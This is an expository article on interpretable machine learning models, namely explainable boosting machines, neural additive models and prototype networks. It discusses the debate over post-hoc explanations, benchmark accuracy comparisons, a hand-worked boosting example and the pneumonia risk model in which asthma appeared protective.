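# Models built to be both accurate and readable: explainable boosting machines, neural additive models and prototype networks

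## Two ways to make a model's predictions understandable

Interpretable machine learning is the study of models whose predictions a person can understand. A model here is a formula that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. A bank may fit one to the records of earlier borrowers to estimate whether a new applicant will repay. Hospitals use similar models to estimate the risk of an illness, and courts use them to estimate the risk of another arrest. Many of the most accurate models contain so many adjustable numbers that nobody can trace how the details of a case lead to a prediction.

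Some researchers restrict the form of the model before training, so that people can read the finished formula. Others train whichever model predicts best and explain it afterwards with a separate method. Three families of models are designed to combine the readability of the first approach with the accuracy of the second: explainable boosting machines and neural additive models, which work mainly on tables of data, and prototype networks, which are best known for classifying images.

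### Black boxes, glass boxes and a refused loan

A black-box model is one where a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because the function is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes this distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a 2018 preprint that became a much-cited journal article in 2019.

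A glass-box model, also called inherently interpretable, has a structure that lets a person read how it makes each prediction. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) counts linear models, lists of if-then rules and generalized additive models as glass boxes. What makes a model readable depends on the field. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. A lender, for example, may require that the estimated risk never falls as a risk factor rises. Limiting the number of inputs would not help with photographs, because a classifier that uses only a few pixels is no easier to understand.

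A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes the common types. A saliency map is a coloured overlay that marks the areas of an image that most influenced the output. LIME highlights the words or image regions that mattered most for one prediction. SHAP assigns each input feature a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

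Credit scores show what can go wrong. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe messages a person might receive from a credit rating agency that keeps its formula secret. In one, the agency congratulates the person on using less than 30% of their available credit and adds that lower is better. In another, it warns that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky to lenders. Someone just refused a loan could reasonably ask whether to borrow less or open more accounts. Both messages may be true in some respect, but neither lets the applicant work out how a given change would affect the score.

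The applicant lacks a faithful explanation. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes what the model used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that convince a judge but misrepresent the model.

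### Rudin's argument and the reply

Rudin argues that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. Her argument rests on a claim about explanations and a claim about accuracy.

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would equal the model and make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, one applicant in ten gets a false account and has no way of knowing it. An explanation can also match a model's predictions but be wrong about how the model makes them. Age and criminal history correlate with race in American arrest data, so an explanatory model built on race could closely reproduce the predictions of a model that never uses race. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica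 made this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest. Saliency maps show where the evidence lies but not how the model used it. In one of Rudin's figures, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", drawn for the same photograph of a dog, look essentially the same.

The first step proves less than Rudin's phrase suggests. An explanation simpler than its model leaves something out, but an incomplete statement can still be true. The stronger point is that, in practice, the person who receives the explanation cannot tell where it fails.

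The second claim is that making a model readable often doesn't reduce its accuracy. Rudin limits this mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of past defaults. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and interpreting the results and correcting the data brought larger gains. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet on data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences. Rudin suggests this may be because many different models often fit finite data with nearly equal accuracy, and a large set of such models probably includes a simple one.

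Chen, Rudin and colleagues tested the claim on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, each with 23 features, which the credit-scoring company FICO had released for a public contest. Their additive model was right in 73.8% of test cases, compared with 73.2% for XGBoost, a widely used black-box method, and 73.1% for the best neural network. Results varied by about two points from one test split to another, so the three models were effectively tied. The tie depended on giving all three models features already divided into intervals. With the original features, XGBoost's accuracy was only 70.9%.

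The claim of "no loss of accuracy" is fair for many comparisons with the black boxes of 2018, but not for comparisons with the best of 2026. *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark for tabular data, rates methods in Elo points, as in chess. In its first results, the explainable boosting machine scored 1,292 and XGBoost 1,446, both tuned and averaged over several versions, while the leading method scored 1,569. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a later ranking of 99 methods on 51 datasets, in which the explainable boosting machine scored 1,254, XGBoost 1,359 and the leading method 1,957. By the usual Elo formula, XGBoost would beat the explainable boosting machine on about 65 datasets in 100, and the new leader would beat it on about 98. That leader is a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance on a great many tables and then applied to new ones without retraining.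 Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so a bank or clinic might not notice the difference on its own data.

There are other arguments for post-hoc explanation. Even Rudin and colleagues grant that neural networks have the advantage on images, sound and text, although they maintain that interpretable networks can match opaque ones there. Many black boxes are already in use, and post-hoc methods can be applied to them without replacing them. These methods also help to find faults. Rudin cites a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment rather than the patient, and concedes that even an explained black box would have exposed the problem. Hatherley and colleagues report an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw saliency maps. The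 maps made them more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) adds that science routinely learns from approximations, provided that someone tests them.

The radiology result shows that the maps were useful, but it doesn't show that they were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imagined system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it, even though none of the highlights would accurately show what the model used.

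### A sum of separate contributions

One readable form is the generalized additive model, or additive model for short. It gives each input feature its own separate contribution and adds the contributions up:

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj)

Here xj is the value of feature j, for instance an applicant's income, and fj is the feature's shape function, a curve that gives its contribution at each possible value. The constant β0 is the starting value before any feature's contribution is added. E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of "yes". The link function g converts that outcome to a scale where the contributions can sensibly be added. When the model predicts a quantity such as a price, g can leave the number unchanged.

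A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but a sum can fall outside that range, so additive classifiers add on the scale of log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 88% about 2 and 12% about −2. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts a sum s back to a probability.

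The lending model of Chen and colleagues contains a shape function simple enough to write out. The feature is an external risk estimate, a summary mark from the credit bureau on which higher is safer. The contribution to the log-odds of default is 1.799 for a mark below 64, then 1.017 up to 71, 0.269 up to 76, −0.326 up to 81 and −1.094 from there on. Drawn as a graph, it is a staircase going down. An applicant whose mark rises from 68 to 73 moves down one step of 0.748, which cuts the odds by a little more than half. (The model has a second stage: it scores ten groups of features in this manner and then combines the ten scores, so these are the odds within one group.)

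A complete sum can be nearly as short. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) fits a small model to the passenger list of the *Titanic* and writes out the sum for one passenger. The constant is −0.010. Sex and travel class together contribute 0.005, age and class −2.012, and sex and the number of siblings or spouses aboard 0.097. The total is about −1.92, which corresponds to odds of 0.147 and a survival probability of roughly 13%. The passenger did not survive. Nearly the whole prediction comes from the age and class term, which lowers the prediction for adults in the lower class, and a reader who doubts the prediction can look up that term and dispute it.

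Each term in Koike's model is a pairwise interaction, meaning that it depends on two features at once. An additive model can include such terms alongside its single-feature curves and display them as heat maps. Interactions let the model express that age mattered differently in first and third class, but they also give people more to read. Koike complains that the curves and maps of current additive models are often too jagged for a practitioner to check against knowledge of the subject, which would mean that the models aren't really understandable.

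A contribution to such a sum changes the log-odds by a fixed amount, but its effect in percentage points depends on the starting probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises a probability of 95% only to 98%.

### Comparison with known cases

The other readable form justifies a prediction with examples. A loan officer reasons this way when judging a new application risky because it resembles several earlier ones that ended in default. The classical version, k-nearest neighbours, finds the k stored cases most similar to the new one and predicts the most common outcome among them. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) treats it as the standard instance of explanation by example, because its predictions depend visibly on particular training cases.

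A person can inspect how the method measures similarity between loan records, such as the distance between two incomes. Comparing photographs pixel by pixel is nearly useless, however, because two photographs of the same bird in different poses have few matching pixels. A prototype network therefore uses a deep network to turn parts of an image into lists of numbers, and compares those with stored prototypes, usually taken from parts of training images. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the similarities. Rudin, whose group developed the best-known design, argues that these prototypes and weights "are the actual computations of the model" and so need no post-hoc explanation.

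### A flexible learner in a readable form

Both forms can use powerful learning methods. The additive formula fixes how the contributions combine but leaves open how each curve is learned. The explainable boosting machine learns the curves by boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, while a neural additive model uses a small neural network for each feature. In a prototype network, a deep network processes the input, and the comparison at the end supplies the explanation. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the aim for neural networks in general as keeping the learning capacity of deep models while building the explanation into the architecture. The hybrids thus combine the flexibility of a black box with a form that a person can read.

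A curve over one feature can show everything the small network behind a shape function does, however complex that network is, so the reader can ignore its internals. No comparable picture exists for the deep network that computes similarity between image parts in a prototype network. A person can see the two patches and their similarity score, but not why the network scored them as similar.

Advocates of glass boxes often assume that a model's design guarantees faithfulness. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, write that intrinsically interpretable models guarantee an exact representation of the model's internal logic. Jacovi and Goldberg argue instead that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify, and that such models should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. They cite the example of attention, a component of language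 networks that assigns a weight to each word of the input. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and ask how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs.

Two tests from earlier work apply directly to the hybrids. The first compares models that make the same predictions. If their explanations differ, the explanations are suspect. Additive models can fail this test whenever features carry overlapping information, because credit can move from one feature's curve to another without changing the sum. The second test, erasure, removes the part of the input that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the prediction changes. For a prototype network, this tests whether the evidence really came from the highlighted patch of a bird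 or a mammogram.

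## The explainable boosting machine: boosted trees in an additive form

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model whose shape functions are built from thousands of very small decision trees by boosting. A decision tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is below a threshold, and predicts one number for each resulting group, or leaf. Boosting fits each new tree to the errors left by all the earlier ones, so the sum of the trees improves a little at a time.

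Ordinary boosting methods such as XGBoost let a single tree split on several features. After hundreds of these trees, nobody can separate the effect of income from the effect of age. An EBM restricts each tree to one feature, so all the trees that use income add up to a single function of income, which can be plotted on one graph.

### From splines to InterpretML

Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced generalized additive models in the 1980s and drew the curves with splines, which are smoothly joined polynomial pieces. Splines tend to smooth over abrupt jumps in real data. In 2012, Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and Johannes Gehrke replaced them with decision trees in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2025) lists single trees, averages of independent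 trees, boosted trees, and a mixture of averaging and boosting among the options. The mixture, which Rudin and colleagues describe as averaging a small set of shallow trees on a single feature at each boosting step, performed strongly.

A year later the same three researchers and Giles Hooker added terms for pairs of features, along with a procedure called FAST for choosing the pairs, and named the extended model GA2M. Caruana and others then applied it to hospital records, where one curve made asthma appear to protect patients from dying of pneumonia. In 2019 Nori and colleagues at Microsoft released InterpretML, an open-source Python package that includes a fast version of GA2M called the "explainable boosting machine". According to InterpretML's project page, an explainable boosting machine can train on 100 million cases in several hours.

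### How training builds a curve

Training starts by dividing each numerical feature into intervals, called bins, that hold roughly equal numbers of cases. A feature such as occupation gets one bin per category. The model then uses only the bin, so two applicants whose incomes fall in the same bin receive the same contribution from income. Finding good thresholds is the slowest part of growing a tree. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021) explain in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* that binning leaves fewer thresholds to try, with little loss of accuracy.

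At first the model is only a constant. For a yes-or-no outcome, that constant is the log-odds of the overall rate. Each case has a residual, which is its actual outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. A shallow tree that may use only the first feature then groups neighbouring bins whose cases have similar residuals. The algorithm averages the residuals in each leaf, multiplies the average by a small number called the learning rate, and adds the result to every bin in that leaf:

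f_k(b) ← f_k(b) + η × (average residual in the leaf that contains bin b)

Here f_k(b) is the contribution of feature k in bin b, and η is the learning rate. The algorithm recomputes all the residuals and does the same for the second feature, then the third. One round of this procedure, called cyclic boosting, ends when the algorithm has updated every feature's contribution, and the next round starts again with the first feature.

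Krúpová and colleagues give a more general version, in which each leaf takes the value that most reduces a chosen measure of error. Insurers can use it to model the number or size of claims. With a logarithmic link function, the contributions add up on a log scale, so each feature multiplies the premium by a factor, as in a traditional insurance tariff.

Each boosting step is small. By default, according to InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* page, a tree has two leaves, and therefore a single threshold, and the learning rate is 0.015 for classification. A feature can have up to 1,024 bins. Training can run for up to 50,000 rounds, but it normally ends earlier because the package sets aside 15% of the data and stops after 100 consecutive rounds without improvement on that data.

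The package repeats the whole process on 14 different samples of the training data and averages the results, a technique called bagging. The averaged model is as easy to read as a single version, because each version is a set of values per bin and so is their average. With other kinds of model, the reader would usually have to interpret all 14 versions. The spread between the versions also gives error bounds for the curves.

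Raising the whole income curve by 1 and lowering the whole age curve by 1 would not change any prediction, so the heights of the curves are arbitrary. The package fixes them by centring, which subtracts each curve's average over the training cases from the curve and adds it to the constant. A contribution of zero then means that the feature contributes as much as it does on average over those cases.

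After training, the trees are no longer needed, because each feature has a lookup table with one number per bin. The code on InterpretML's *EBM Internals* page computes a prediction by starting from the constant, finding the bin for each feature value and adding the number stored there. A reserved bin holds the contribution of a missing value. The curve on the screen plots this table, which is why Greenwell, in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, calls the explanations exact. They describe the model's arithmetic exactly, but the curve may not be true of actual borrowers or patients.

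Most published descriptions, including the one above, cover the original algorithm, but the package has since changed. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page, a February 2024 release turned on two additions by default. One is a set of heavily restrained early rounds that give each curve a smooth basic shape. The other is greedy boosting, which picks the feature expected to give the largest improvement instead of taking the features in turn. With the current defaults, the passes through all the features serve mainly to measure how useful each one is. The developers warn that the additions can raise accuracy but also change the curves. Setting the share of greedy steps to zero gives something close to the older behaviour.

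### Two rounds by hand

Suppose a lender has records of eight borrowers, four of whom defaulted. The two features have two bins each: income is low or high, and payment record is late or on time. Half the borrowers defaulted, so the constant is 0 and every borrower starts with a predicted probability of 50%. A learning rate of 1 keeps the numbers large enough to follow. The table shows the residuals at the start and after each tree.

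| Borrowers | Outcome | Start | Round 1, income | Round 1, payments | Round 2, income | Round 2, payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with low income, late | defaulted | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.385 | 0.347 | 0.315 |
| 1 with low income, on time | repaid | −0.500 | −0.562 | −0.508 | −0.548 | −0.511 |
| 1 with high income, late | repaid | −0.500 | −0.438 | −0.492 | −0.452 | −0.489 |
| 2 with high income, on time | repaid | −0.500 | −0.438 | −0.385 | −0.347 | −0.315 |
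| 1 with high income, on time | defaulted | 0.500 | 0.562 | 0.615 | 0.653 | 0.685 |

The income tree goes first. The four low-income borrowers have residuals of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which average 0.25. Low income therefore gets a contribution of +0.25 and high income −0.25, and the predicted probabilities become 56% and 44%. The payment tree is then fitted to the new residuals. The four late payers have residuals of 0.438 three times and −0.438 once, which average 0.219, so late payment gets +0.219 and punctual payment −0.219.

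The second round repeats both steps. It adds 0.162 to the contribution of low income and 0.148 to that of late payment and subtracts the same amounts from the opposite bins. The finished tables contain ±0.412 for income and ±0.366 for payment record. Each table already averages zero because every bin holds four borrowers, so centring changes nothing.

A new applicant with a low income and late payments gets a score of 0 + 0.412 + 0.366 = 0.778. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−0.778)) converts this to a default probability of about 68.5%. An applicant with a low income who has always paid on time gets a score of 0.412 − 0.366 = 0.046, which converts to about 51%.

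The two features are equally informative in these data, since each has three defaulters in its riskier bin and one in the other. Income's contribution was larger only because its tree came first. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first round would have given 0.002500 to low income and 0.002497 to late payment, so the order would hardly have mattered. That is why the method takes tiny steps over many rounds. If training continued until the residuals in every bin averaged zero, both contributions would settle at 0.805 and the first applicant's probability would reach 83%.

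### How FAST chooses pairs

In this example, even a fully trained sum of two curves gives a 50% probability of default to the two borrowers with exactly one risk factor, neither of whom defaulted, and 83% to the three borrowers with both, all of whom did. No change to either curve can correct both errors, because the residuals within each bin already cancel out. The model needs a term that depends on income and payment record together.

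FAST looks for such patterns in the residuals of the finished single-feature model. For each pair of features, it sets a threshold on each feature, dividing the cases into four quadrants. It uses the average residual in each quadrant as the prediction there and calculates how much this reduces the sum of squared residuals. It tries the possible thresholds, takes the largest reduction as the pair's score, and ranks all the pairs by score.

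In the lending example, the quadrant averages are 0.17 for borrowers with both risk factors, −0.5 for each of the two mixed groups, and 0.17 for borrowers with neither. Using these averages cuts the sum of squared residuals from 1.33 to 0.67, though with eight borrowers this could easily be chance. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, and growing a full model for each would take far too long. FAST instead stores running totals of residuals and case counts over the bins, so it can find any quadrant's average with a few additions and subtractions, without going back to the individual cases.

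The package boosts the selected pairs in a second stage, using up to 64 bins per feature by default. Each pair term is then a grid of at most 64 by 64 numbers, which fits in one heat map. A reader can check a handful of these maps as completely as the single-feature curves.

Pair terms make the single curves harder to interpret. If a model contains a term for income and age together, the income curve alone no longer gives the full effect of income. Krúpová and colleagues point out that the same total can also be divided between curves and heat maps in more than one way. This is a problem for a lender who requires that risk never rise with income. InterpretML can force a finished curve to go only up or only down, but this doesn't change the pair terms, so the lender must also exclude every pair that involves income. The documentation advises against imposing the rule during training, because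 boosting may then compensate through a correlated feature, where the violation is harder to see.

### Accuracy against black boxes

When Nori and colleagues introduced the package in 2019, they compared the EBM with four other methods on five datasets. The four included LightGBM, another boosting method, and a random forest, which averages many large trees. The comparison used AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

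| Dataset (cases) | EBM | LightGBM | XGBoost | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (303) | 0.916 | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| Breast cancer (569) | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Telecom customers leaving (7,043) | 0.851 | 0.835 | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.804 |
| Adult income (32,561) | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Credit card fraud (284,807) | 0.975 | 0.685 | 0.981 | 0.950 | 0.979 |

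The EBM came first or tied for first on four of the five. These results are now mostly of historical interest. Every method ran with its default settings, and the EBM's clearest win came on a dataset of only 303 patients. LightGBM scored 0.685 on the fraud dataset, where all the other methods reached at least 0.95. Its defaults were probably unsuitable for data in which about one transaction in 500 is fraudulent. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, beat the EBM on the fraud dataset. The developers' later results were less favourable. In their 2021 paper on privacy, Nori and colleagues used eight datasets, and LightGBM outperformed the EBM in over half of the experiments without privacy protection.

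In a wider comparison, *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) tested five models from the additive family: splines, the EBM, the neural additive model, and two other neural models, GAMI-Net and ExNN. It compared them with linear or logistic regression, a single decision tree, a random forest, two boosting methods and an ordinary neural network. The twelve datasets ranged from 205 to 103,904 cases, and the EBM could use ten feature pairs. Counting ties, a black box had the best score on eight datasets and a model from the additive family on five. The EBM was the best interpretable model on six.

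Zschech and colleagues describe the gaps between the two groups of models as very small. On the seven classification tasks, the largest gap was 0.012 in F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. On the five tasks with a numerical outcome, the largest gap in root mean squared error, roughly the typical size of an error, was 0.019. This was for hourly bicycle rentals, where the EBM's error was 0.060 and XGBoost's was 0.041, a difference of nearly 50% that a rental company might well notice. For California house values, the EBM's error was about 11% higher than XGBoost's. On violent crime rates, though, the EBM had the lowest error of all eleven models, just ahead of linear regression.

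One of the additive family's five wins also provides little evidence about readable models. ExNN tied for first place in predicting which bank customers would accept an offer, but it mixes all the features before it draws its curves, and Zschech and colleagues found the result hardly interpretable.

The same study found large differences among additive models. The neural additive model had the worst score on most datasets because, with its default settings, it fitted noise in the training data. It was also slow to train, taking about 50 minutes per run on the largest dataset, a survey of airline passengers, compared with 31 seconds for the EBM and less than a second for XGBoost. Zschech and colleagues acknowledge that default settings are a weak basis for judging a method that needs careful tuning.

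Members of the same group addressed the problem two years later. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on twenty tabular datasets. The group tuned every model, in 68,500 runs overall, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on such data. This conclusion means that a readable model need not always be less accurate, but it may still be modestly less accurate on average, as the larger public rankings described earlier suggest.

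### Accuracy against other readable models

The January 2026 study by Billa and colleagues compares how well interpretable methods predict, without including black boxes. It covers twelve methods, of which nine were tested on numerical outcomes and seven on yes-or-no outcomes, with four in both groups. The tests used 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes, far more than the earlier comparisons.

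On numerical outcomes, the EBM had the best average rank. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data, came second, and a direct comparison found no statistically significant difference between their scores. Linear models did much worse. The EBM also stayed among the top three when Billa and colleagues withheld a quarter of the range of outcomes from training and tested the models on that quarter. On yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had only a slight advantage, and most of the other methods overlapped too much to rank clearly.

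To keep the models small, Billa and colleagues gave the EBM at most two pairs and between 100 and 200 boosting rounds, while the package allows 50,000 rounds by default. The EBM ranked first among the models compared despite these limits, so the study probably understates its accuracy. An earlier comparison had ranked IGANN, a neural additive model, ahead of the EBM on small datasets. Billa and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier researchers allowing the EBM no pairs.

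Additive models with similar accuracy can give different explanations. Zschech and colleagues trained several to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The age curves had roughly the same shape, though the EBM's had sharp steps where the spline was smooth. The capital gains curves differed from model to model. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs*, report that different training algorithms sometimes learn different things from the same data.

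### Where the additive form falls short

An EBM with single and pair terms cannot represent an effect that depends on three features at once. For example, suppose an alarm sounds when an odd number of three switches are on, and every combination of switches is equally common. Knowing the state of one or two switches leaves the probability of an alarm at 50%. Every curve and heat map would therefore be flat, and the model would predict 50% in all cases. A decision tree that splits on all three switches would be right every time. Few real datasets are this extreme, but weaker three-way effects may explain part of XGBoost's advantage on some of them. Users can add three-way terms to an EBM by hand, but each term needs a separate heat map for every value of the third feature.

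Raw images are a much worse fit. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a full model would have that many curves and about 11 billion candidate pairs. The curves would also mean very little, because the brightness of one pixel is almost no evidence of whether a bird is present, and if the camera moves slightly, the same part of the bird falls on different pixels. Sound recordings have the same problem with shifts in time. In text, a word's contribution depends on the words around it, often on more than one.

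Even on suitable tables, an EBM can grow too large to read. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) points out that cyclic boosting gives every feature at least one term, whereas ordinary boosting can ignore irrelevant features. The model also adds terms for pairs of features. The paper gives the default number of pairs as ten, but the package's current default is three times the number of features for classification and five times for numerical outcomes. By default, a classifier with 100 features would have 100 curves and 300 heat maps. A reader could still look up every contribution to one prediction, but few people would study all 400 graphs before approving the model.

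For numerical outcomes, InterpretML reports that 25 to 50 pairs per feature tend to give the best accuracy but are usually too many to interpret. With 100 features, even 25 pairs per feature means 2,500 heat maps. The developers suggest training with more pairs than the user wants and then dropping the less important ones. A user who does this should measure accuracy again, since benchmark scores for the larger model do not apply to the reduced one.

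A short model can still contain a pattern that an expert would reject. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) describes EBMs as both accurate and transparent, but cautions that their explanations may not be justifiable by expert knowledge of the field. An expert therefore has to look at the curves and decide which ones to believe.

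## The pneumonia risk model: a dangerous pattern found by reading the curves

Expert judgment matters most when a pattern predicts well but is unsafe to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes such a pattern in a model that estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The model's curves showed a lower risk for patients with asthma than for those without it.

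### A neural network judged too risky

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Pneumonia accounted for more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987 and cost over $3 billion. The researchers hoped to run a clinical trial in which a model would estimate each patient's risk before a doctor decided whether to admit them.

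Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. For each method, they counted the deaths among the patients it rated safest. Whether they took the safest 10% or the safest 60%, the death rates for the eight methods were within one percentage point of each other. They estimated that it would take at least 27,000 test patients to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and any of the other methods. However, Caruana and colleagues report a wide gap on a second pneumonia dataset, where a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77.

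Another method produced if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give a typical rule, which predicts high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60. On one of the pneumonia datasets, the program also produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death, but doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

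The researchers assumed that the neural network had picked up the same pattern. They could have fixed that, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they were more worried about patterns they had not found. If hospitals also treated pregnant women with special care, the network might rate pregnancy as protective and recommend sending these women home, and nobody would be able to see the mistake. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the wrong pattern about asthma, but as a single visible weight that anyone could change.

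### The same records twenty years later

Caruana, who had worked on the original project, used GA2M, the additive model with pairwise interactions, to reanalyze the records of the 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died. Each record had 46 features, including age, earlier illnesses, blood tests and X-ray findings. The model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairwise terms, shown as heat maps and chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. The team trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

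| Model | AUROC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Additive model with interactions | 0.858 |
| Additive model without interactions | 0.854 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

The additive models came first, but by small margins, and the test group included only 451 deaths. Much of their lead over logistic regression came from how the team prepared the data. The team gave logistic regression age, blood pressure and similar measurements in intervals drawn up by medical experts. When the additive model used the same intervals, it lost about 0.01, most of its advantage. The table omits the neural network of the 1990s, but Caruana and colleagues put its lead over logistic regression on these records at about 0.02, which would put it roughly level with the new model.

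The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph with two levels, the lower one for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In the slides for a later talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana adds that people with asthma also tend to seek medical help sooner.

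### Accurate on the records, harmful at the hospital door

A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die after intensive care, but 20% would die if they stayed at home. A model trained on hospital records predicts 5%. The test patients with asthma also went to intensive care, so about 5% of them died and the prediction looks right. If a hospital then uses the model to send home everyone whose predicted risk is below 6%, patients with asthma lose the treatment that kept their risk at 5%, and 20% of them die. A larger test set from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those patients would have received the same care.

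The Pittsburgh researchers knew in general that their data had this weakness. Ambrosino and colleagues note that the database covered only hospital patients, so any model built from it predicts who dies in hospital. Cooper and colleagues explain that using such a model for admissions requires assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption does not hold for asthma patients. A trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home would have supplied the missing data, but Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical because some severely ill patients would end up at home.

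The same curve can be right for another purpose. In his slides, Caruana calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the asthma effect, because the forecast has to include the effect of that care.

### Other odd curves

The additive model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Researchers on the 1990s project had noticed neither pattern. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating further before changing the curves.

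The heart-rate curve had a different fault. Risk was high for very slow and very fast heart rates and flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute. This looks medically sensible, but the team found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

The age curve was harder to judge. It was level up to 50, climbed steeply from 66 to 90 with small jumps at 67 and 86, and dropped after 100. The jump at 67 might come from changes in activity or health insurance at retirement, and the jump at 86 might come from doctors treating patients over 85 differently. The drop after 100 might be noise, since few patients were that old, or those patients might have been unusually robust. Caruana and colleagues could not settle any of these questions with the data they had.

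### Editing a curve

The simplest repair is to set the asthma term to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the prediction. Because the terms are centred, this doesn't shift the average score. But zero is probably too low for a patient with asthma who might be sent home. An expert can instead redraw the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The right value can't be estimated from the hospital records, so it has to come from medical knowledge or other data.

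Editing one term leaves the others unchanged, so the edit's direct effect is easy to predict, but the repair may be incomplete. Many people with asthma also wheeze or have chronic lung disease, and the model has a separate term for each. Those terms may partly reflect the benefit of intensive care, and editing the asthma term doesn't change them. Any heat map that involves asthma also needs checking.

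Deleting the asthma column and retraining could make matters worse, because the terms for wheezing and lung disease might absorb the effect, and fewer readers would recognise it there. Caruana therefore insists in his slides on keeping potentially problematic features in the model. Each feature's own term then collects much of the unwanted effect, and an expert can remove it.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a browser-based tool for such edits. It displays one term at a time. A user can select part of a curve and flatten it, replace it with a straight line, force it to rise or fall throughout, or set it to zero. The tool recalculates accuracy after each edit, shows how the affected patients differ from the rest, and keeps a log in which users can record their reasons.

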